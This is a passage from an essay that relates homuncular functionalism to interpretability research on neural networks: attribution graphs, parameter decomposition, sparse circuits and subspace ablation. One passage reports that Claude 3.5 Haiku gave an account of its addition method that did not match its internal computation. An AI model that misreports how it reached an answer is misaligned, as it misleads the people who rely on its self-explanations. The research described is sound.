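Suppose a group of neurons predicts the next sound and becomes more active whenever the prediction is wrong. People hear unexpected sounds when they learn a new list of words, so a brain scan would show the group active during learning. The group would respond in the same way to a slammed door, but a researcher looking for an encoder might well think she had found one.

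A mismatch between mental states and the brain structures that produce them would be a problem for Dennett, because he wrote in his 2017 book that a complete science of consciousness has to align the two. Gessell and De Brigard suggest that researchers may have to settle for the best mapping they can find, and ask whether Dennett would then regard it as real or only useful.

Treating neurons as agents is less clearly the source of the danger. A clerk in a purchasing department may care only about his wages, but his department still buys paper, and an explanation of how it does so need not mention wages. Similarly, a neuron could seek dopamine and also help to store a memory. The third step concerns what a neuron seeks, but the conclusion depends on what groups of neurons do. The two hierarchies could also fail to match even if neurons wanted nothing. Units in a connectionist network have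 no aims, and they may still have no job that a psychologist would recognise.

Dennett could also appeal to his virtual machines. A word processor has a spelling checker that a programmer can change or remove, but no circuit on the chip is devoted to checking spelling. The circuits only add, compare and store, and the same ones run the rest of the program. In his 2008 answer, Dennett wrote that neurons gain by contributing to trends at "virtual machine levels", where human purposes become visible. Encoders and retrievers might exist at those levels, even if no patch of brain tissue is devoted to them.

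This is a good answer to the claim that a psychological analysis is false if its parts don't match the brain's. But we know that the word processor has a spelling checker because somebody wrote one, and nobody wrote the brain's programs. Without a test, a psychologist could blame every failure to find a retriever on looking at the wrong level. Dennett therefore needs a way to show that a virtual part is there, for example by predicting which abilities will suffer when it is disrupted.

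### Does the regress come back?

Moving the mindless parts from the neuron to the molecules inside it adds a step or two to the division, which remains finite. But Dennett can no longer say that every level is stupider than the one above. Suppose that part of the visual system detects edges. A few logic gates could do that job, so we can describe it with almost no mention of beliefs or wants. If Dennett is right, though, the neurons that do it explore and compete, and we need those terms again to describe them, so by that measure intelligence falls and then rises as we go down the levels.

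Dennett's answer to the regress still works after his revision. Neurons' talent for finding connections helps to explain how the brain learns, so it needs explaining too. But the regress arose because the inner viewer needed the very ability he was supposed to explain. A neuron that looks for better connections doesn't have to recognise a tree, or know that it is helping someone else to recognise one. It only has to respond to the chemicals that reach it, and biologists can explain how it does this by the molecules inside it. The same would be true if, as Figdor argues, neurons literally decide. The revision does, however, give psychologists less reason to expect the brain's parts to match the boxes in their flow charts.

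## Methods for dividing trained networks into parts

Researchers can read every weight and signal in an artificial network, change any of them, and run the network again, which nobody can do with a brain. But a list of a billion weights explains no more than a list of a billion neurons would, so researchers still have to choose what to count as a part.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers. A series of layers processes this list, each adding its result to it. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a set of neurons, which process one token at a time much as the hidden units of the 1980s did. The attention part usually consists of several "heads" that run in parallel.

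Layers, heads and neurons are the obvious parts to start with because engineers built them in, but they often don't have separate functions. A whole layer contributes to almost everything the model does, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A single behaviour can also be spread across several heads. In a small model with six heads per layer, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*) found one head that mostly attended to the previous token, as a head in many language models does, but some of the weights responsible for this behaviour were in other heads.

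### More features than units

One likely reason that neurons are hard to interpret is superposition. Van Gelder used this word whenever the same units represent several things. Researchers who study language models usually mean something narrower. The network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature a direction in its activity and letting the directions overlap. (A feature here is something about the text, such as its being in French.)

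The patterns for dogs and cats in the earlier example were at right angles, so neither affected the other. Two units have room for only two directions at right angles, but they can represent three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Sport | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dates | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, we multiply each unit's activity by the feature's number for that unit in the table and add up the results. If the text is in French and has nothing to do with sport or dates, French scores 1 and the others score −0.5. If it is in French and about sport, the units' activities are 0.5 and 0.87, so French and sport both score about 0.5 and dates score −1. In both cases, only the features that are present score above 0. But if all three are present, the activities cancel out and every feature scores 0, as if none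 were present. This kind of code therefore works well when few features are present at once, as is usual in text.

Unit 1 helps to represent all three features, so we can't give it a job of its own. The three directions have jobs, but a homuncular functionalist who knew only the units' activity would have to find them among infinitely many directions.

### Tracing sparse features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how researchers at the AI company Anthropic look for the right ones:

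1. They train a second network to imitate the model's neurons. It has to reproduce what the neurons add to the list of numbers, but it has far more units, and training penalises it for using many at once. They call these units features. The largest imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.
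2. They label a feature by reading texts in which it is active.
3. For a particular prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight between them. A feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which.
4. They remove features that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about a fifth of what the graph explained. They then group similar features by hand.
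5. They go back to the original model, suppress a group of features and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the imitation, not the model itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to the answer, Austin. If Texas was an intermediate step, replacing it with another state should change the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

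### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths that work at the same time, rather than adding column by column and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. One path estimates the size of the answer, going from features for numbers near 36 and near 59 to a feature for sums of about 92. The other finds the last digit, going from features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 to a feature for sums that end in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can reach the right answer even if its estimate is slightly off.

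The path for the last digit goes through a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which looks like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such entries and can't detect the sum directly. Suppose a single feature had to detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5. It would add a signal from the first digit to a signal from the second and turn on if the total was above a threshold. Together, the pairs 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 involve the same four signals as the pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both of the first two pairs are above the threshold, at least one of the others must be too, although their sums are 4 and 6. The exclusive-or gate needed hidden units for the same reason.

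Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by suppressing parts of them. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the size estimate stayed mostly intact and the model output 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for size disrupted the estimate but did not change the last digit. This is good evidence that the model has two paths. The details fit less well, because by the same logic suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model output 91.

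Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got its answer. Its reply described the school method of carrying the 1, but the graph contained no such step. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, separately from learning to add. A theorist who relied on the model's reply, or on how people usually add, would have wrongly concluded that the model had a part that carries.

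The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in unexpected places, such as a reference to volume 36 of a journal called *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation that began at minute 6 would end. Cummins would say that the feature's function is to help date a publication in one analysis and to help time an observation in the other, though it does the same thing in both.

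Features for addition are unusually easy to label, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. When they had only ordinary texts, they made many mistakes, such as labelling the feature for 6 and 9 as one for any sum that ends in 5. Most features of a language model concern much vaguer things than arithmetic, and nobody can list every case.

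The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The best imitation of a smaller model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. To make up the difference, the researchers add correction terms to each graph. These terms influence other features, but the researchers can't explain them. In the graph for a badly garbled request for malicious software, almost everything in the part for the garbled words was a correction.

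The graphs also do not explain attention. They include the information that a head brings in from earlier tokens, but not why the head attended to those tokens. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer B to a feature that was active at the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the step that most needs explaining.

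Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but found none. The imitation had divided what looks like one simple job among many features, and larger imitations tended to divide such jobs further. We can't tell from this whether the model itself divides the job in that way.

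### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid building an imitation by dividing the model's own weights. The weights of the unit that scored dogs and cats were the sum of a dog contribution and a cat contribution, and we could delete either one without changing the other animal's score. Parameter decomposition is a search for contributions like these throughout a network, where nobody knows in advance what they are. Bushnaq and colleagues call them components, and set four requirements:

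1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. On any one input, the model needs as few of them as possible.
3. The components it needs give the right output whichever of the others are also present.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the demand for simplicity, someone could declare the whole network to be a single component and stop there.

Requiring the output to stay the same whichever other components are present is a very strict test. Suppose one component raises the score of a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so both seem unnecessary, but deleting either one alone changes the score. The test therefore counts both as needed. It also rules out a cheat resembling Block's jukebox, in which someone invents a separate component for every text, designs it to give the right output for that text, and calls all the others unnecessary.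 This would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly without revealing anything about how the network works. It fails the test because the components invented for other texts would spoil the output if they were put back.

Bushnaq and colleagues keep the components simple by building them out of rank-one subcomponents. The weights connecting one set of units to another form a table, and a table is rank-one if we can make it by multiplying each number in one list by each number in another. One list determines what the subcomponent reads, and the other determines what it writes. If it reads with 1 and −1 and writes with 2 and 3, the table has the rows 2, −2 and 3, −3. Given inputs of 4 and 1, it reads 4 − 1, which is 3, and writes 6 and 9. Its output is always a multiple of the same pattern. A table can contain more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method also works when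 features are in superposition.

While the subcomponents train, another network learns to predict which of them the model needs at each token. The researchers then delete the rest, wholly or in part, and training adjusts the subcomponents so that the output changes as little as possible. They choose some deletions at random and others by adversarial ablation, in which a search procedure looks for the combination that does the most damage.

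Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained themselves. They allowed almost 39,000 subcomponents, but the method used only about 10,000, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Raising the limit did not increase the number used. This suggests that the method is less prone to splitting one job into many than the imitation networks, which kept using more features as they grew.

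### A princess and her crown

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts that the next word is "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could make this prediction on its own, and found only six. Four carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to the next word. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. When the researchers deleted every subcomponent except these six, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

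Six parts are few enough to understand, but they have probably left something out, because they do better than the whole model. When the search procedure could choose which of the other subcomponents to bring back, and how strongly, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six can produce the right word, but they can't suppress the parts of the model that make other words more likely.

When Bushnaq and colleagues required the prediction to survive such interference, they needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the search could lower the probability to 0.443. They traced the main paths through this larger set but did not try to understand all of it. For "The prince lost his crown", they needed 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also in the set of 150. The smallest set for the prince also had six members, and when they used it on the sentence about the princess, the model predicted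 "his". The model therefore seems to default to male pronouns unless something in the sentence indicates otherwise.

If a subcomponent does a certain job, then changing what it writes should change how the model does that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that was active at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but not at colons in general. When they changed its writing list to point towards the letter "o", the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

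They admit that they cherry-picked this example because the model had a few subcomponents that dealt only with emoticons. They also compared the edit with the ordinary method of training a small adjustment to the weights on examples. When trained on 947 examples, the adjustment had fewer side effects than the edit by hand. When trained on 10, it had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more elsewhere. So the edit supports their account of what the subcomponent does, but it isn't yet a better way to change a model.

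The decomposition also fails its own strictest requirement. It withstands a short adversarial search fairly well, but a search sixteen times as long finds deletions of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to survive every attack, since a clever enough search can exploit noise, but they haven't settled how much it should survive. As they also point out, their graphs measure how strongly one subcomponent influences another but don't give the rule by which it does so, so nobody could calculate the model's answer from the graph alone.

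### Bigger models and sparser ones

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) combine the two approaches in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They also split weights into rank-one components, but link each component to a feature it reads from or writes to the model's activity. They train the components to reproduce the output of the table of weights they came from, rather than the whole model's final output. This makes the method practical for larger models. They tried it on one table of weights in Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters.

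Cao and colleagues tested whether the components made sense by using a language model as a judge. They gave it four texts in which one component was active and one text in which a different component was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For components of Qwen, the judge was right 57% of the time with their method and 22% of the time with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

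This result is a problem for the older method, but the test only measures whether a component is active in similar texts, not whether it performs the function we attribute to it. Cao and colleagues also left out the requirement that the output survive arbitrary deletions, because it had mixed or harmful effects on their results. Their editing experiment is more convincing. They chose a feature in Qwen, deleted the components that seemed to affect it most, and compared this with deleting the same number at random. The effects of the chosen deletions were 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as those of the random deletions. With the older method, the chosen deletions did no better than random ones.

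One table of weights is a small fraction of Qwen. Cao and colleagues divided only one model in full, GPT-2 small from 2019, and got 442,368 components. In one layer, a component active in texts about NBC, ABC and Fox passes its signal to another active in texts about news in general.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained networks to be easier to divide. During training they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest networks, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had few connections. They trained these networks on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units that could do it with every other unit held at its average activity. These sets were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

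One task is to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The network does this in three steps:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the signal from the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the signal of the second neuron from there.
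3. If the copied signal is positive, the network predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

The complete diagram has 12 units and 9 connections, and leaves nothing out.

Gao and colleagues used their explanation of another task, closing nested lists in Python, to predict a mistake. A list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets. The network detects nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. If the explanation is right, the network should fail to detect nesting when the list is very long. It did fail, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. This successful prediction supports the explanation more strongly than a plausible label would, because the mistake would have been hard to expect without knowing how the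 network tracked brackets.

Networks like these need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. They interpreted three sets of units by hand, picking ones that looked simple, and each set took about a day. They also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

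### Discharged or only relabelled?

The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds is fairly good by Cummins's three measures. A network that memorised every sum of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries. Finding the last digit takes at most 100, one for each pair of digits, and looking up an entry is a different type of ability from adding. The organisation also matters, because neither path could find 95 without the other. The explanation is weakest for the path that estimates the size of the sum. Adding roughly takes less sophistication than adding exactly, but it is still adding, so this step explains adding by an ability of much the same type.

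This explanation completely eliminates at least one homunculus. The feature for 6 and 9 only has to turn on when two signals arrive together, as Block's AND gate does, and this takes no intelligence. This describes the imitation, and it applies to the model only as far as the experiments with suppressed features support it. Those experiments could have contradicted the explanation, but their results mostly agreed with it.

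The explanation of "The princess lost her crown" is less successful. Knowing that a princess is female takes less sophistication than choosing the next word of a sentence, and carrying that information from one word to the next is a different type of ability. But in the version with six subcomponents, the organisation is only two paths that both make "her" more likely. Any more complex organisation must be in the version with 150 subcomponents, and the explanation doesn't describe what most of those do.

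Dividing the model into mindless subcomponents is not progress in itself, since its neurons were already mindless. The question is how mindless parts produce the right pronoun, and the label "female" mainly describes when a subcomponent is active. Even as a description of that, the label is not quite right, because one of the four subcomponents on this path also responds to scientific writing. I think Bushnaq and colleagues have discharged a small part of this capacity and relabelled much of the rest. They themselves call their account far from complete.

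So far, researchers have explained the simplest abilities most completely. Only the network that matches quotation marks has no homunculi left, and that ability was very simple to start with. Gao and colleagues also had to train a special network to get such a clean result.

Even for addition, where researchers can now describe much of the model's method, the hardest part remains unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognises that a journal reference or a table of observations calls for addition. Fodor's little man faced a similar problem, because he had a pamphlet for each task and somehow had to find the right one.

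## Tests of whether the parts found are real subfunctions

Nobody has a list of the true parts of a language model, so nobody can check a proposed division against the right answer. We can make that check for a computer chip. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. Like Block's multiplying machine, it has registers and adders, and the adders are made of gates. In this chip, the gates are made of tiny switches called transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would reveal this hierarchy.

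In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing 1,565 of them made no difference, and removing 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only some of the games. Each transistor helps with something simple, such as adding two digits, but a neuroscientist who found one whose removal stopped only *Donkey Kong* might wrongly conclude that its job was to run that game. If *Donkey Kong* adds binary numbers large enough to need the eights column and the other games don't, damage to the adder for that column will stop only *Donkey Kong*.

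Neuropsychologists prefer stronger evidence called a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only the first of two abilities and damage to another part impairs only the second. For example, one patient can't recognise faces but reads normally, and another can't read but recognises faces. The chip could also show a double dissociation. If *Space Invaders* needs subtraction and *Donkey Kong* doesn't, damage to the part that subtracts will stop only *Space Invaders*. The two games would then depend on different parts, but neither part would have the function of running a game. Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum, instead of starting a game.

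The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, as a nerve cell in the visual system might, but they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method that infers influence from timing correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and its signal for switching between reading and writing memory, but nobody could have worked out from them how the chip adds.

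Researchers who study neural networks can avoid some of these mistakes by testing the specific job they think a part does. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a final 6, they checked what happened to the last digit of the sum, not just whether the model still worked. But many feature labels are based mainly on the texts in which the feature is active, and this kind of evidence can mislead, as it did with the transistors that seemed to respond to brightness.

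### Directions instead of units

Removing one unit at a time can also hide parts that do exist. Suppose two units together encode an object's distance and brightness. Each step of distance adds about 0.71 to both units' activities. Each step of brightness adds 0.71 to the first and subtracts 0.71 from the second. In effect, the network has turned its two axes by 45 degrees. The rest of the network recovers the distance by adding the two activities and multiplying by 0.71, and the brightness by subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by 0.71.

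If the distance is 4 and the brightness is 2, this is what happens when we remove something:

| Removed | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Distance read | Brightness read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.24 | 1.41 | 4 | 2 |
| Unit 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | 4.24 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance direction | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| Brightness direction | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4 | 0 |

We remove the distance direction by subtracting what distance contributed to each unit, which is 2.83. Removing a direction spoils one reading and leaves the other exactly right. Someone who tested only units would conclude that the two functions are inseparable, because removing either unit spoils both readings. A set of such directions is a subspace, and it may involve every unit in a network.

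A rotation is enough in this example because the two directions are at right angles. Suppose instead that distance adds only to the first unit, while brightness adds equally to both. The activities are now 6 and 2. No rotation gives each quantity its own axis, but we can still separate them. The second unit's activity gives the brightness, and subtracting it from the first unit's activity gives the distance. This requires a general linear map, which can stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them.

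### Clusters of units that share a step

Functions seem to line up with units in some trained networks but not in others. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, built on a 2019 experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained each network on 20 simple tasks of the kind neuroscientists give animals. The networks were recurrent, which means their activity feeds back into them, so they can remember. Some clusters of units specialised, and when Yang and colleagues silenced one, only tasks that shared a certain computation got worse. But their method did not find such clusters in networks of tanh units, whose activity can range from −1 to 1.

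Driscoll and colleagues trained similar networks on 15 tasks and silenced clusters one at a time. Silencing one cluster impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. Silencing another impaired performance on tasks that required responding in the opposite direction to a signal, but hardly affected tasks that required responding in the same direction. These clusters therefore perform steps that several tasks share, which makes them much better candidates for Cummins's subcapacities than a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

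Driscoll and colleagues also found independent evidence for such subcapacities in how the networks learn. One task is to remember a direction and then respond in the opposite one. They took a network already trained to remember a direction in one task and to respond in the opposite direction in another, then trained only the weights that signal which task it is doing. It learned the combined task about as well and as quickly as a network trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never been trained to respond in the opposite direction learned it much more slowly.

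Driscoll and colleagues thought that tanh networks contain the same clusters but spread each one across many units. They argued that computations interfere less if their patterns of activity are at right angles, which means that their unit-by-unit products add up to 0. If no activity is negative, this can happen only if the patterns have no active unit in common. If activity can be negative, patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) can share every unit and still be at right angles. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025), two kinds of network whose units never go below zero also behaved alike on simpler tasks, while tanh networks behaved differently. The sign of the activity is probably not the whole explanation, because some of the 2019 networks had tanh units with the negative half cut off, and most of these formed few clusters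 too.

### Removing a subspace

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) directly tested the idea about tanh networks. For a pair of tasks, they fitted a map that gives each task its own subspace and puts everything else in a third, residual subspace. A simple readout can do each task from that task's subspace. They then ran the network on new trials, set one subspace to zero at every step and measured how much accuracy fell on each task.

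One of their experiments used ten networks that see a moving, coloured pattern and have to judge either its motion or its colour. These are the average accuracies:

| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual subspace | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Saha and colleagues score a division by subtracting the larger of the two unintended losses from the smaller of the two intended ones, counting negative results as 0. The intended losses here are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the score is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Because guessing gets half of these judgements right, even a perfect separation would score only about 0.37. Neither groups of units nor rotations scored much above 0 on this task.

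Their main experiment used networks trained on 11 tasks. They compared responding in the opposite direction to a signal with picking the stronger of two signals, two tasks that share no computation:

| Kind of division | Units that stay above zero | Tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces after a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

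Searching for a better way to group the tanh units raised their score only to 0.08. So the tanh network has separable parts, as Driscoll and colleagues suspected, but removing units alone would not have revealed them.

The table covers only one pair of tasks. Saha and colleagues also tried two pairs that do share a computation, and no linear map scored above about 0.05 in either kind of network. In one of these pairs, both tasks required comparing two signals, but one task put a delay between them. That pair could never show a full double dissociation, because a network that can't compare signals can't do either task. This should not trouble a homuncular functionalist, for whom the parts would be comparing and remembering rather than the two tasks. A method that looks for one subspace per task isn't designed to find those parts.

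A sufficiently flexible map might create a separation that wasn't there. Saha and colleagues checked for this in the networks that judge motion and colour. Their fitted maps scored 0.26 on average in this comparison, against 0.001 for random maps that stretched the activity just as much and 0.01 for maps fitted after shuffling the correct answers. In an image model, the method also correctly failed to separate a picture's exact content from the digit it showed, because the content determines the digit. I think these controls rule out the possibility that fitting alone produces the result. However, the researchers still have to name the two functions in advance, so the method can test a proposed division but can't discover one. Removing the residual subspace lowered performance on both judgements by about 15 points, so the networks rely on something there that the researchers haven't yet labelled.

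In the same networks, Saha and colleagues also found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and of the colour quite well, but removing them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks carried the information along these directions without depending on them, so evidence gathered without removing anything can mislead about which parts matter to a network's performance.

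Their results for image and language models are open to this doubt. The paper's abstract describes them as effects of ablation (removing parts), but the experiments only compared which items lie close together in each subspace. In the image model Swin-Base, an image's neighbours in the "style" subspace shared its artistic style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the "content" subspace did. The corresponding figure for content was about 5. Groups of units gave figures of about 1 for both, and random labels also gave figures close to 1. Saha and colleagues did similar tests for grammar and meaning in small language models such as GPT-2 XL. These tests show that we can read the two kinds of information separately, but not that the models use them separately. Saha and colleagues say the next step is to remove the content subspace and check whether the model stops recognising objects but can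 still judge textures.

### Replacing a network with smaller ones

If a division is correct, we might expect the parts, put back together, to do what the whole did. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, turned this into a test for networks that sort things into categories. They make one copy of the network for each category and train a procedure that chooses half the units to remove from each copy. Every copy then scores how well an input fits its own category, and the highest score wins. The division succeeds if it meets three conditions:

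1. On the fifth of inputs where the original network's choice was closest, the copies together disagree with it at most 10% of the time.
2. Of the units that at least one of two copies uses, the two have no more than half in common.
3. Each copy lacks at least 30% of the original units.

Lee and colleagues concentrate on borderline cases because two networks can agree on every easy case and still place the boundary between categories differently. The second condition rules out methods that keep nearly the same network for every part. The parts produced by one existing method for removing weights disagreed with the original network only 1% of the time, but all 14 had more than 99% of their units in common.

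Lee and colleagues tested four combinations of network and task, and only one passed. A small version of the language model BERT passed when sorting texts into 14 categories, with a disagreement of 5% and a largest overlap of 36%. The same kind of model failed when sorting news stories into four categories, with a disagreement of 21%. Two image networks also failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can largely be divided in this way and image models often can't, but one success in two attempts is weak evidence for the claim about language models.

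Even the success gives us little reason to think that each category has units of its own, because the parts that passed were about as distinct as two random halves of a network would be. Two such halves share about a quarter of all the network's units and together cover about three quarters, which is an overlap of a third. The failures don't settle much either, because Lee and colleagues divided the networks only by units, and in Saha and colleagues' image model, groups of units failed where subspaces seemed to work.

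The test also checks for a kind of division that would not help much with the regress. A network that decides whether a text belongs to one category must be nearly as sophisticated as one that chooses among 14, and it uses the same type of ability. By Cummins's measures, such a division would explain rather little even if it passed the test.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one division of the same system can pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, which was small enough to search exhaustively. They found many sub-networks that computed the function perfectly without the rest of the network, and several consistent accounts of what the units in a single sub-network did. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in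 the network that might carry them out. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in more than one place.

A network could contain several complete sub-networks. The pair of hidden units described earlier, which detect "at least one input is on" and "both", can compute exclusive-or, but so can a pair that detect "only the first" and "only the second". Suppose a network has all four units, and its output unit subtracts the signal for "both" from the sum of the other three and turns on at 0.5. If exactly one input is on, the result is 2, and otherwise it is 0. With either pair alone, the result is 1 or 0, so the output is still correct. Two researchers could each find a different pair and publish different explanations, but they would disagree only if each claimed to have found the whole mechanism.

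Two accounts of the same units are harder to reconcile. Imagine a network with two hidden units, which turns its output on if the first unit's activity exceeds the second's by at least 0.2:

| Inputs on | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If we count any activity above 0.5 as a "yes", unit 1 detects that at least one input is on and unit 2 detects that both are. If we instead set the threshold at 0.9 for unit 1 and 0.2 for unit 2, the units swap roles, and this account also fits every row of the table.

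An experiment can decide between these two accounts. We turn on one input and force unit 1 up to 1.0, its value when both inputs are on. The difference rises to 0.6, so the output stays on. If the second account were right, unit 1 would now be signalling "both" and the output would have turned off. So the first account is right. Méloux and colleagues used this sort of test to match algorithms to the network, and more than one algorithm passed, which is troubling. But their networks were tiny, and we can't tell from this example how many rival explanations a large model would allow.

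### Is there a correct division to find?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think researchers should stop looking for the one true division of a network. They agree with Kästner and Crook (2024) that people who study the insides of networks are looking for mechanisms in the biological sense. Biologists describe mechanisms at many levels, none more real than the others. Williams and colleagues would therefore judge a division by how well it helps people understand causes and predict and change what a network does.

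This is sensible advice about levels, and Lycan would have agreed with it. But it doesn't help us choose between the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because those explain the same behaviour at the same level. If two of them are equally good for prediction and control, a pragmatist can use either, but someone who wants to know which algorithm the network follows still has to choose between them.

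Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network acquires an internal structure as it learns to handle new cases, and that this structure determines a single ideal explanation of what the network does, which they call the ur-explanation. They count a proposed explanation as faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer; giving the same outputs is not enough.

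Their standard gives the right answer for the network with four hidden units. An explanation that mentions only one pair reproduces every output but leaves out half of what goes on inside, so it isn't fully faithful. The standard is less helpful for the units that could swap roles. Both accounts of those units describe exactly the same activity and differ only in how they interpret it, so we couldn't choose between them by matching activity and needed the experiment.

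How much a homuncular functionalist should worry about rival divisions of the same system depends on what the theory is for. One correct division that ends in mindless parts is enough to stop the regress, and a second would do no harm. Cummins, who allowed more than one interpretation of a structure, could also accept several divisions. Lycan needs more, because his theory of pain requires a fact about whether a system contains a damage detector and which of its states belong to the detector.

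Even if a network has a single correct explanation, people might not be able to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that explaining networks depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they learn to generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The successes with addition and quotation marks fit the conjecture, but people already had simple methods for both. The harder cases are abilities that nobody knew how to program, such as recognising what is relevant, because the network's parts may do jobs for which we have no concepts.
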